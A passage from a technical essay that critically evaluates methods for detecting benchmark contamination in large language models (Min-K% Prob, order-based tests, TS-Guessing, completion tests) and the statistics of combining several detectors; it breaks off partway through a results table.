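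*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Min-K% Prob to support the claim that its datasets were largely absent from the models' training data, but it prints the rule backwards, so that a score above the threshold means the text was unseen.

### What the screen's threshold compares

Sun and colleagues had no benchmark examples that they knew a given model had or had not seen, so they used each model's own scores on WikiMIA and, for GSM8K, LiveBench as thresholds. They were right to set a separate threshold for each model, because no single threshold could have worked for all of them. On ARC-Challenge, gemma-7b scored −14.11, while the other thirteen candidates scored between −8.45 and −6.41.

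The trouble is that the benchmark and the comparison text differ in more than whether the model has seen them. Let *b* be the score that a model would get on a benchmark it had never seen, and *m* the amount by which exposure has raised that score. Let *w* and *n* be the same quantities for WikiMIA. The screen flags the model if *b* + *m* ≥ *w* + *n*, or

*m* ≥ (*w* − *b*) + *n*

The right-hand side should be close to zero so that the screen flags any appreciable effect of exposure. But it contains *w* − *b*, the difference in style and difficulty between exam questions and encyclopedia articles, and *n*, the model's memory of the Wikipedia articles.

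Style and difficulty seem to affect the published scores strongly. All fourteen candidates scored higher on ARC-Challenge than on MMLU or TruthfulQA. This may be because grade-school science questions use plainer language, which is a simpler explanation than all fourteen having had more exposure to ARC-Challenge. Plainer language would also help explain why all three of the detector's flags fell on that benchmark.

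All fourteen models scored higher on LiveBench, which represents unseen text, than on GSM8K. A model that had memorised GSM8K should score higher on GSM8K, and a clean model might score about the same on both. Some of the newer models may have trained on LiveBench, but vicuna-7b-v1.5 came out in 2023, before LiveBench's release in 2024, and it still scored −6.09 on LiveBench and −7.31 on GSM8K. That gap must come mostly from the text itself. For Qwen2.5-32B the gap was 4.17, so its least likely tokens in GSM8K would have had to become about 65 times as probable before the screen flagged it.

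Training on the WikiMIA articles raises the score a model must reach on a benchmark to be flagged. Suppose a contaminated model scores −7.5 on a benchmark. If it never trained on the WikiMIA articles and scores −8.0 on them, the screen flags it. If it did train on them and scores −7.0, it passes, even though its exposure to the benchmark is the same. Most candidates had probably trained on at least the older articles. Most also came out in 2024, so they could have trained on the newer half, which has articles from 2023. Sun and colleagues do not specify which half they used.

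Llama-3.1-8B passed with a score of −7.43 on ARC-Challenge, while Llama-3.2-1B failed with −7.97, even though a lower score is less suspicious. The larger model scored only 0.54 higher on ARC-Challenge but 3.07 higher on WikiMIA, so its threshold for failing was much higher. Its WikiMIA score may be higher because it memorised more of Wikipedia, or simply because it is better at predicting names and dates. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

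The other two flags were very narrow. OLMo-7B's was the exact tie, at −8.27. The margin for gemma-7b was 0.11, so its least likely tokens were typically about 12% more probable in ARC-Challenge than in WikiMIA. Sun and colleagues report no margins of error for these scores. Other detectors flagged both models on TruthfulQA, so Min-K% Prob was decisive only for Llama-3.2-1B.

### Seen and unseen text from the same source

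A better threshold would help only if the score responds to memory, and WikiMIA is weak evidence that it does. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate its seen and unseen excerpts without using a language model. Their simplest method labeled an excerpt "seen" if the latest date in it fell before 2023. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it identified 52.3% of the seen excerpts. A classifier that used only which words appeared identified 94.7%. Min-K%++, the best published attack on the same dataset, identified 43.2% with access to the model.

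In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) got much the same result from word counts, with an AUROC of about 0.99 on WikiMIA. The most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023". A model trained before 2023 will assign low probability to the vocabulary of later events whether or not it has memorised any older article, so Min-K% Prob could score well on WikiMIA without detecting memorisation. These results don't prove that it works by picking up dates, however.

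The remedy is to draw both halves from the same source and period. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) did this with the Pile, a public collection of text whose creators had set aside a test portion. Duan and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which EleutherAI had trained on the rest. For the largest, with 12 billion parameters, Min-K% Prob had an AUROC of 0.521 on the Pile as a whole and 0.517 on its Wikipedia articles. When they replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones from August 2023 onwards, the AUROC rose to 0.719, almost exactly the average that Shi and colleagues had reported. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the original experiment, so they do not attribute the whole difference to dates.

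They also tested whether a threshold chosen on one kind of text works on another. They set thresholds that gave false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the newer Wikipedia articles, then applied them to unseen text from the Pile. The false alarm rates there rose to 10.3%, 24.3% and 35.0%. The screen applies a threshold set on Wikipedia articles to exam questions, which is a bigger change in the kind of text, and it could flag too many questions or too few.

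The exception was code from GitHub, where Min-K% Prob reached an AUROC of 0.683 for the largest Pythia model. But Duan and colleagues had removed unseen texts that overlapped heavily with the training data, and because code is so repetitive, the remaining files were unusual. Meeus and colleagues could separate the same seen and unseen files with an AUROC of 0.679 using word counts alone. On the other parts of this dataset, where word counts were nearly useless, they tested older attacks and five newer ones that had supposedly improved on them, and none did significantly better than guessing.

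Even the Pile's own split has a flaw, because EleutherAI removed duplicates from the training portion for some Pythia models but not from the test portion. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using a version of each model saved partway through training. Pythia's training data were in random order, so Wang and colleagues could treat text from before the save as seen and text from after it as unseen, with no other reason for the two to differ. Classifiers without access to the model scored near chance, as expected on a fair test, with AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.505. The attacks also scored near chance on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with AUROCs of 0.489 to 0.502 for Min-K% Prob and 0.489 to 0.499 for Min-K%++.

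| Seen and unseen text | Study | AUROC of Min-K% Prob |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia before 2017, Wikipedia after 2022 | Shi and colleagues | 0.72 (average) |
| Wikipedia in the Pile, Wikipedia from August 2023 | Duan and colleagues | 0.719 |
| Wikipedia in the Pile, split at random | Duan and colleagues | 0.517 |
| The whole Pile, split at random | Duan and colleagues | 0.521 |
| The Pile before and after a saved version | Wang and colleagues | 0.489–0.502 |

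These results don't rule out a small effect. The standard error in Wang and colleagues' test was about 0.013, so they could easily have missed a true AUROC of 0.52. Duan and colleagues used 10,000 seen and 10,000 unseen texts for the whole Pile, for a standard error of about 0.004. Their AUROC of 0.521 is therefore probably not due to chance. Their results also improved slightly with model size, and several of the screen's candidates are larger than any Pythia model.

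Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection and sorted the methods by their assumptions, which fell into eight kinds. Min-K% Prob depends on one of the simplest, that seen text has higher probabilities than unseen text and that some threshold separates the two. Fu and colleagues tested three of the eight assumptions and found that methods based on them did no better than guessing on text from pretraining. They suggest that models may learn the general patterns of their training data without memorising individual passages. Comparing a benchmark directly with the training data needs no such assumption, but none of the developers of the ten leading models they checked in October 2024 had disclosed the data.

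Researchers still use WikiMIA. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attacks in 2024, most of them tested on WikiMIA or on datasets with the same flaw. *Gap-K%* (2026) introduces another detector and tests it on WikiMIA and on the dataset that Duan and colleagues compiled.

### Stronger attacks and pooled scores

Most of these negative results concern passages that a model was trained on roughly once, as part of an enormous corpus. Copies of a popular benchmark may appear on many websites, and repetition makes detection easier. Duan and colleagues tested models trained on the same data for one to fourteen passes and found that the attacks improved steadily with the number of passes.

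Shi and colleagues also tested Min-K% Prob on benchmark items. They further trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on 27 million tokens of text, into which they had inserted 200 examples from each of several benchmarks. They held back another 200 from each for comparison, so the detector could not rely on differences in date or subject. The AUROC was 0.74 for TruthfulQA, 0.91 for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and 0.98 for IMDB (film reviews).

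This is the best evidence that Min-K% Prob can detect benchmark contamination, but the conditions were favourable. The examples appeared at the very end of the model's training, in a corpus that was tiny by pretraining standards. The result also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. At a tenth of the original rate, the AUROC fell to 0.64 for BoolQ and 0.56 for TruthfulQA. At the original rate, Min-K% Prob was only slightly better than ordinary perplexity, with an average AUROC of 0.86 against 0.84.

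A reference attack makes better use of the model's probabilities by subtracting the error that a second model makes on the same passage, which partly corrects for the passage's difficulty. For the largest Pythia model, this gave Duan and colleagues an AUROC of 0.558 on the whole Pile, compared with 0.513 for that model's error alone and 0.521 for Min-K% Prob. But they had tried several reference models to find one that worked, and the same one gave only 0.488 on Wikipedia text for OLMo-7B. Wang and colleagues report that Hayes and others have since succeeded with attacks that train many reference models from scratch. Wang's group lacked the resources to run such an attack, and few researchers who only want to choose a starting model would have them.

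Pooling scores across passages takes fewer resources. If Min-K% Prob has an AUROC of 0.521 on single passages, and the scores are independent and normally distributed, the average score of 100 seen passages would exceed that of 100 unseen ones about 70% of the time. With 1,000 of each, the figure rises to about 95%, but it falls to 57% if the model saw only a tenth of the 1,000 passages presumed seen. Dataset inference combines weak evidence in this way to test a whole collection of texts at once.

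Pooling scores may work less well on real text. When Meeus and colleagues pooled scores over entire scientific papers from the Pile, the results were barely better than guessing. Passages from one paper share a subject and a style, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated passages. Separate benchmark questions may be more independent.

The screen already pools scores from 817 to 1,319 questions per benchmark, but this reduces only the random variation between questions. The model vicuna-7b-v1.5 would still have scored about 1.2 points higher on LiveBench than on GSM8K, no matter how many questions Sun and colleagues had added. To benefit from pooling, they would have needed a second set of questions that no candidate could have seen and that were as similar as possible to the benchmark's own.

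## Testing for remembered order and remembered wording

Min-K% Prob needs unseen text that closely resembles the benchmark, and such text is hard to find. The Sharded Rank Comparison Test avoids this problem by comparing the benchmark with the same questions in a different order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases the test on exchangeability, which means that a dataset's items could just as well have come in any other order. Training on a benchmark file often presents the questions in their published order. If question 13 follows question 12 several times in training, the model will assign question 13 a higher probability when question 12 comes before it. A model that never trained on the file should, on average, assign the published order no higher probability than any other.

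### Published order and shuffled order

In the basic version, a permutation test, the researcher joins all the items into one long text and records the log-probability that the model gives it. The researcher then shuffles the items *m* times and counts the shuffles that score higher than the published order. If there are *h* of these,

p = (*h* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

Suppose the published order scores −1,536 and one of nine shuffles scores higher. Then p = 2/10 = 0.2, which is little evidence of contamination. Nine shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.1, even if the model has memorized the file, so smaller p-values require more shuffles and more computing. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) applies the test to 27 model-benchmark pairs. Correcting for that many tests lowers the threshold to 0.00037, and the study used 10,000 shuffles per pair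 so that p-values could fall below it.

The permutation test also requires the published order to beat nearly every shuffle. Some shuffles may score well for reasons unrelated to memory, for example because they put two near-identical questions side by side. Oren and colleagues therefore developed the sharded version, which Sun and colleagues used in the screen:

1. Cut the file into *r* blocks of consecutive items, called shards.
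2. Compute the log-probability of each shard in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within each shard many times, and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the average from the published order's score to get a difference, *sᵢ*, for each shard.
5. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the mean difference is above zero.

Here is an invented example with five shards:

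| Shard | Published order | Average of shuffles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −310 | −313 | 3 |
| 2 | −295 | −296 | 1 |
| 3 | −322 | −321 | −1 |
| 4 | −301 | −305 | 4 |
| 5 | −308 | −311 | 3 |

The mean difference is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, so t = 2 / (2/√5) = 2.24. With five shards, the p-value is about 0.045, and the screen would flag the model. The p-value can become extremely small without billions of shuffles because the published order only has to score above average fairly consistently.

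The test controls its false alarm rate by comparing the benchmark with shuffled copies of itself. If the model is uncontaminated and the benchmark is exchangeable, the published order is equivalent to another random shuffle, so it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. The difficulty and style of the questions don't affect this rate, since every shuffle contains the same questions. For the sharded version, the guarantee is approximate, and the proof assumes that the items are independent draws from the same source.

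The guarantee fails if the published order follows a pattern that makes it more probable than a shuffled order even under a model that has never seen the benchmark. Oren and colleagues checked for this with two such models as negative controls: BioMedLM, trained only on biomedical papers, and GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The test flagged one or the other on 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files, so the researchers left those files out. In *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual evaluation, the test flagged instruction-following versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral on several datasets at a threshold of 0.001. One of these datasets, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage, and keeping those together would make the published order more probable. But the test did not flag Gemma's base version, so grouping is probably not the whole explanation.

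Statistical power has no such guarantee, because it depends on what the model retained from training. Oren and colleagues give the extreme example of a model whose parameters contain a hidden, encrypted copy of the benchmark, which would be nearly impossible to detect.

### One copy, four copies, ten copies

To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They shuffled the examples in each of ten test sets so that the order could not follow a natural pattern, then inserted each set into the training data between 1 and 100 times.

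| Copies | Test sets | Sharded test's p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.156, 0.478, 0.462 |
| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | all below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50 | PIQA, two MMLU subjects | effectively 0 |
| 100 | one MMLU subject | effectively 0 |

The test flagged every set with ten or more copies and none with a single copy. In a second experiment with 1, 2, 4 and 7 copies, it began to flag some sets at two copies, and Oren and colleagues put the limit of detection at around four. In their conference slides, they give a detection rate of about 50% for two to four copies and call detection at low copy counts a major open problem.

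These figures may not carry over to the models being screened. Larger models memorise more, which should help the test. But the planted sets made up about a thousandth of the training text, a far larger share than a benchmark would have in a corpus of trillions of tokens. They also had exactly the order and format that the test later used.

Oren and colleagues tested released models and found the lowest p-value, 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy. They considered this result borderline given the number of tests. They argue that the models are unlikely to have seen most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times. This argument assumes that a detection limit measured on one small model also holds for larger models with different training data, and it covers only copies in the published order.

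The test is likely to miss several kinds of exposure:

- A model may meet the questions singly, on separate web pages, or in a different order. Fine-tuning usually has this effect too, since developers tend to treat each question as a separate example and shuffle them.
- A developer may have reworded or translated the questions, or changed their format.
- The training data may contain the material from which the benchmark's creators took their questions, such as the professional exams behind parts of MMLU, but not the benchmark itself.
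- The model may have seen only a small part of the file, so that most shards show no effect.

Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, tried the order test on a harder case. They fine-tuned Llama-2-70B for three passes on 25% to 100% of the questions from six benchmarks, replacing the original answers with step-by-step solutions that the model had written. They kept some of the order by packing four consecutive questions into each training example. At the 5% level, the test flagged only one of the six contaminated sets, the training questions of the reading benchmark DROP. For MMLU, where the model had trained on every question, the p-value was 0.81. They used only 100 items and ten shards per set, so a full-sized test might have done better.

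The screen ran 56 order tests, and clean models would produce about three flags by chance at the 5% level. Its single flag, for OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA, is therefore weak evidence of contamination. However, Sun and colleagues report p-values below 0.5 on TruthfulQA for 12 of the 14 candidates, whereas p-values for clean models on an exchangeable benchmark should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Many of the models may have had mild exposure to the benchmark, or related questions may be next to each other in the file. A negative control such as BioMedLM would help distinguish these explanations, but Sun and colleagues report scores only for the candidates.

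The MMLU results depend on how Sun and colleagues chose 50 questions from each of 20 subjects. If they took consecutive questions, the sample kept the original order. If they chose at random, most questions lost their original neighbours, so there was little remembered order for the test to detect.

### Supplying a hidden wrong answer

A model that has memorised a benchmark should be able to reproduce details that nobody could work out from the questions. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a test called TS-Guessing, short for Testset Slot Guessing. One version hides an important word in the question. The version used in the screen hides a wrong option and shows the model which of the others is correct. Hiding the correct option would not reveal contamination, since a model could supply it from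 knowledge of the subject without having seen the benchmark.

To score a guess, ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has *L* words, the hidden option *h* words and the guess *g* words,

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*h* + *g*)

Suppose the hidden option is "The plant absorbs water through its roots" and the model guesses "The plant takes in water through its leaves". The shared sequence is "The plant water through its", so the score is 10/15, or 0.67, although leaves are the wrong part of the plant. Short options can also score well by chance, as when a guess of "wind energy" for "solar energy" gets 0.5.

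Deng and colleagues excluded questions with yes-or-no options, mathematical symbols or very similar options. For TruthfulQA they used a looser filter, which removed only very short questions and one category of simple ones. These are their results on the two benchmarks that the screen also tested:

| Model | MMLU, exact matches | MMLU, ROUGE-L | TruthfulQA, exact matches | TruthfulQA, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
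| ChatGPT | 52% | 0.69 | 12% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 0.67 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0% | 0.06 | 2% | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 0.12 | 15% | 0.61 |

In one case, the question asked which option was not a nonstate actor threatening the United States, and the correct answer was China. ChatGPT supplied the hidden option, "Drug traffickers", word for word. As a positive control, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, and its exact matches rose to nearly 100%. This shows that the test can detect heavy, recent exposure, but the experiment did not measure how well it detects weaker exposure.

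Nor did Deng and colleagues set a score above which a model counts as contaminated. Their only cut-off, a ROUGE-L of 0.65, served to remove questions whose options were too alike. The screen's threshold of 0.4 therefore has no support in the original work, though the results do not depend much on its exact value. Any threshold from about 0.32 to 0.40 would have flagged the same three pairs. The scores in those pairs also stand out from those of other developers' models:

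| Flagged pair | Score | Median for other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B on ARC-Challenge | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-3B on MMLU | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| gemma-7b on TruthfulQA | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The threshold applies to the average score over a benchmark, so a model can have memorised many items and still pass. If it scores 1 on the items it has memorised and averages 0.15 by guessing on the rest, it must have memorised about 29% of the benchmark to reach 0.4.

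### Guesses without memory, and memory without guesses

A capable model can often work out a question's wrong options, because question writers choose ones that people might believe. If a question asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the visible options are carbon dioxide, nitrogen and hydrogen, the hidden one is probably oxygen. *FinExam-10K* (2026) offers indirect evidence from finance exams. On 369 hard questions, the most popular wrong option attracted a median of 92.3% of the models' wrong answers, compared with 60.5% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Those models were picking from a list, which is easier than writing the option. But *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) describes a method that simulates students' misconceptions to generate wrong answers that match those of expert question writers.

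The best check is to run TS-Guessing on questions that no model can have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on newly written questions about machine learning and finance. All the hidden options were numbers, formulas or phrases of at most five words. The models guessed a small percentage of them exactly and did much better on older benchmarks. Exposure may explain the difference, but the options in the older benchmarks may also be more predictable.

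Without such a check, researchers can easily overinterpret a correct guess. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) ran both versions of TS-Guessing on 513 MMLU questions with six models. They counted a question as contaminated if the model supplied at least half the words of a hidden option or the exact word missing from the question. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions, which they took as strong evidence that the models had memorised most of them. But the models reproduced only 14.2% of the hidden options exactly, and a missing word is often obvious from the rest of the sentence. Reddy M and Karmakar assumed that an uncontaminated model would almost never succeed and did not test the models on unseen questions.

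Their result for DeepSeek-R1 is especially doubtful. The model gave no exact matches in either version but had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%, which they interpret as a distinctive kind of memory. A fault in how they collected or scored its responses seems more likely, because in the same study it answered only 29.2% of a set of ordinary four-option MMLU questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

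The answers to a TruthfulQA question often repeat the same phrases, so a model can get a fair ROUGE-L score by imitating the visible options. This would explain why Mistral-7B scored 0.61 with only 15% exact matches, and why most of the screen's candidates scored higher on TruthfulQA than on the other two benchmarks. The repetition also weakens the evidence that gemma-7b was contaminated.

The test can also miss contamination. A model can learn a benchmark from text that contains only the questions and correct answers, such as a page of worked solutions or an instruction dataset whose developers dropped the other options. That exposure would raise the model's accuracy but teach it nothing about the wrong options.

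A model may also score low because it does not do the task. Deng and colleagues found that most of the other open models they tried gave the correct answer to the question, whatever the instructions. DeepSeek-V2-Lite may also have failed to follow the instructions in the screen. It scored between 0.02 and 0.05 on the three benchmarks, while vicuna-7b-v1.5, an older and smaller model, scored between 0.12 and 0.27. Scores that low suggest that DeepSeek-V2-Lite was not producing plausible wrong options at all, and if so, its pass is almost no evidence that it is uncontaminated.

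### Finishing a question from its opening words

Partial-prompt completion, which Wu and colleagues used to argue that Qwen2.5 was contaminated, measures recall more directly, but the screen did not include it. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) describes an early version in which the model was given the dataset's name and the opening text, and GPT-4 judged whether the continuation matched.

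That version failed on the model that Samuel and colleagues had contaminated. They tried ten items from each set and found no exact or near matches, even for the two benchmarks the model had trained on in full. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the number of near matches fell from four before fine-tuning to none afterwards, although the fine-tuning data included a quarter of the benchmark.

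Recognising a text may be easier than reciting it. In *Data Contamination Quiz* (2025), Golchin and Surdeanu ask the model to pick an item's original wording from versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and report finding more contamination than with completion. Samuel and colleagues object that the altered versions often read less naturally, so a model can pick the original without remembering it. On a similar quiz on MMLU items, their model scored 29% before contamination and 33% after, while guessing would give 25%.

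Anand made the best recent measurement of the completion test's false positives and false negatives, using seven open models from four families: Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, Olmo-3-7B, and two R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math models on the output of its reasoning model R1. Anand gave each model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of the words in each MATH-500 problem and compared the continuation with the real ending. Anand flagged continuations with a ROUGE-L of at least 0.75 and recorded exact matches separately.

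The results depended heavily on how much text was left to complete. These are the percentages of MATH-500 problems flagged when the models saw the first 60%:

| Model | All problems | 8 words or fewer left | 25 words or more left | Exact matches, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.6 | 20.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.6 | 31.5 | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
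| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Between 49% and 73% of each model's flags came from endings of at most eight words. Ending length also matters when comparing benchmarks. The median ending is 22 words in MinervaMath and 11 in MATH-500, and the test flagged at most 3.3% of MinervaMath's problems. The low completion rate that Wu and colleagues report for Qwen2.5 on MinervaMath is therefore weaker evidence that the model had not seen the benchmark than the contrast with MATH-500 suggests.

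To measure false alarms, Anand used 60 problems from the AIME competitions of 2025 and 2026. All seven models were released before the 2026 problems, but Qwen3 and Olmo 3 could have been trained on the 2025 ones. When prompted with 40% or 60% of a problem, no model produced an exact match. At 60%, the looser ROUGE-L criterion flagged 2.1% of continuations overall and 6.7% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. At 80%, ROUGE-L flagged 13.1% of continuations, and 8.6% were exact matches. On the 2026 problems alone, 6.2% were still exact matches, and every model produced at least one. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the first 80%.

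Stock phrases explain only part of the false signal. Before the main experiment, Anand registered a prediction that at least 30% of the MATH-500 flags would disappear after allowing for wording shared by problems of similar length. Only 21% did, though the other three registered predictions held. Most of the false signal seems to come from features of individual problems, such as final words that repeat a quantity the problem has already defined.

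Anand therefore compared each model with the other families on the same problem, and kept a flag only if those families' median ROUGE-L was below 0.5. At the 60% point, this left 11.4% of MATH-500 problems flagged for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and no more than 1.6% for any other model. The signal for Qwen2.5 persisted at 40% and 80%. However, if several families have memorised the same problem, it will look predictable and lose its flag.

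### Missing recall in distilled models

The R1-Distill models are the most worrying case for anyone who relies on a pass. The larger one is built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reproduced more than half of the MATH-500 endings in Wu and colleagues' test. Yet after comparing the results with other model families, Anand flagged only 0.2% to 3.4% of problems for the two distilled models, depending on the model and prompt length. Distillation may have removed the ability to reproduce the problems while leaving the benefit of having seen them. Anand calls the result consistent with missed contamination but not proof of it. Proving it would require showing that the distilled models still score higher on MATH-500 because of the earlier exposure, which Anand did not test.

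Anand also looked for MATH-500 in training data. Olmo 3's developers had removed benchmark matches from the later stages of its training data but not from the pretraining data, which has no searchable index, so Anand searched the corpus of its predecessor, OLMo 2, for a run of words from the middle of each problem. The search found a 15-word run for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to have one, and a 25-word run, which is very unlikely to match by chance, for 77 of 219. Most of these matches came from specialised mathematics data, the kind that Olmo 3's developers had cleaned. DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text, contained the 15-word runs for only 28 problems.

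The test flagged 1 of the 28 problems that appear in the web text and 16 of the 163 that appear in neither collection. If Olmo 3's flags reflected memory, they should have been more common among the 28. The comparison could easily have missed a modest effect of exposure, because it had only 28 such problems and used a predecessor's corpus in place of Olmo 3's own. Still, the flags seem more likely to reflect predictable endings than recall. The comparison cannot show how often the test misses contamination, because nobody knows which problems Olmo 3 saw.

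Anand recommends giving the model at most 60% of each problem and either reporting results by the length of the ending or requiring at least 15 remaining words. Anand also recommends counting exact matches rather than using a ROUGE-L threshold, and running the same test on new problems in a similar style and on models from other families. These measures mostly guard against false alarms. Anand's only advice about missed contamination is to treat a negative result as weak evidence, because a model can pass even when its base model was heavily contaminated. The study covers only mathematics and no base models, but the same caution applies to TS-Guessing, which also depends on a model's ability to reproduce what it has read.

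## What requiring every detector to agree gains and costs

Running three detectors makes sense because they fail under different conditions. Shuffling a benchmark's questions before training defeats the order test but not Min-K% Prob, and leaving out the wrong options defeats TS-Guessing but not necessarily the other two. Sun and colleagues combined the three with the unanimity rule, which removes a model if any detector flags it on any benchmark. The combination acts as a single test with its own false alarm rate and miss rate.

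### False alarms add up, and misses may multiply

Take a single model-benchmark pair and three detectors with false alarm rates α₁, α₂ and α₃ and miss rates β₁, β₂ and β₃. If the detectors err independently, then

combined false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)

combined miss rate = β₁ × β₂ × β₃

Suppose three detectors make independent errors, and each falsely flags 5% of clean pairs and misses 20% of contaminated ones. If a pair passes only when none of the three flags it, the combined false alarm rate rises to 14.3%, nearly the sum of the three rates, and the combined miss rate falls to 0.8%.

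Whether the detectors make errors independently matters much more for misses than for false alarms. However their errors are correlated, the combined false alarm rate is between 5% and 15%, while the combined miss rate can be anywhere from zero to 20%. If the three detectors always miss the same pairs, running all of them finds no more contamination than running one.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule converts these error rates into the probability that a pair is contaminated even though it passed. Let π be the share of contaminated pairs among all the candidates, *B* the probability that a contaminated pair passes, and *C* the probability that a clean pair passes. Then

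P(contaminated, given a pass) = π*B* / (π*B* + (1 − π)*C*)

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 pairs are contaminated, so π = 0.6, and that every detector has a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Detectors | Contaminated pairs that pass | Clean pairs that pass | Contaminated share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent, 80% power | 5 | 343 | 1.4% |
| Three that err together, 80% power | 120 | 380 | 24% |
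| Three independent, 10% power | 437 | 343 | 56% |

A pass from three strong, independent detectors is close to proof that a pair is uncontaminated. If those detectors all make the same errors, a pass from all three is no stronger evidence than a pass from one. A pass from three weak detectors, even independent ones, barely lowers the starting estimate of a 60% chance of contamination. If only 20% of the pairs had been contaminated, about 18% of those that passed all three weak detectors would still be contaminated.

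A researcher therefore needs to know the detectors' power on the models and benchmarks being screened, which Sun and colleagues did not measure. The original validations don't help much either. According to Samuel and colleagues, those for Min-K% Prob and the order test included neither ARC-Challenge nor GSM8K, two of the four benchmarks in the screen.

### Why the same contamination escapes several detectors

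Fu and colleagues' review classifies the three detectors under different assumptions, but all three require the model to have retained something exact from the benchmark file, whether its wording, its sequence or its wrong options. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models reproduced text word for word only after repeated exposure, and in which larger models did so more readily. A model trained on each question only once, or only on a translation, may have retained nothing exact, in which case all three detectors will probably miss the contamination.

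An invented example shows how much the assumption of independence matters. Suppose half of the contaminated pairs left an exact trace, which each detector finds independently 80% of the time. The other half left no trace, so each detector flags them only 5% of the time, the same rate as for clean pairs. Each detector's average power is then 42.5%. A researcher who assumed independence would multiply the miss rates, get 19%, and conclude from Bayes' rule that 25% of passing pairs are contaminated. The true miss rate is 43%, because nearly all the misses come from the half without a trace. The true share of passing pairs that are contaminated is also 43%, by coincidence.

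More detectors of the same kind would not help. Contaminated pairs without a trace pass as often as clean ones, so each added detector removes the same proportion of the 300 traceless pairs as of the 400 clean ones. The contaminated share of passes therefore cannot fall below 300/700, or about 43%.

Evidence from image classifiers conflicts with this. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three attacks, each with a false alarm rate of 10%, on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. The attacks found largely different training images. Even three copies of one attack, trained on the same data with different random seeds, disagreed about many of the images. Combining attacks raised the AUROC by 36% over the best single attack and, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, found five times as many training images.

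These results support using several detectors to check whether a model was trained on a particular item. Screening a whole benchmark is different because each detector's score already combines hundreds of questions, so differences between questions largely average out. The remaining misses depend on factors that affect the whole model-benchmark pair, such as how many copies of the benchmark the model was trained on and in what form, and these can weaken all the detectors at once.

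### Five detectors on a model with known contamination

Samuel and colleagues compared five detectors on GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama-3-70B and Llama-2-70B, using eight datasets. Two of the detectors, Min-K% Prob and a reduced version of the order test, need token probabilities, so they ran only on the Llama models. The other three were the completion test, the quiz in which a model picks an item's original wording, and a new quiz in which it picks which of four items comes next in the dataset.

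The detectors hardly agreed. Across all the results, the rank correlations between them ranged from −0.198 to 0.320, and the correlation between Min-K% Prob and the order test was 0.040. Samuel and colleagues conclude that the five methods cannot all be right. The correlations are hard to interpret because contamination is indicated by a low p-value but a high quiz score, so a positive correlation between the two means that the detectors disagree. Correlations near zero also don't show that the detectors' miss rates can be multiplied together, since two detectors that produced only noise would be uncorrelated too.

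The Llama-2-70B that they contaminated on purpose is more informative, because its exposure is known. They trained it on all, some or none of the items in each set:

| Set | Share trained on | Min-K% score, before and after | Order test p-value, before and after | Next-item quiz, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
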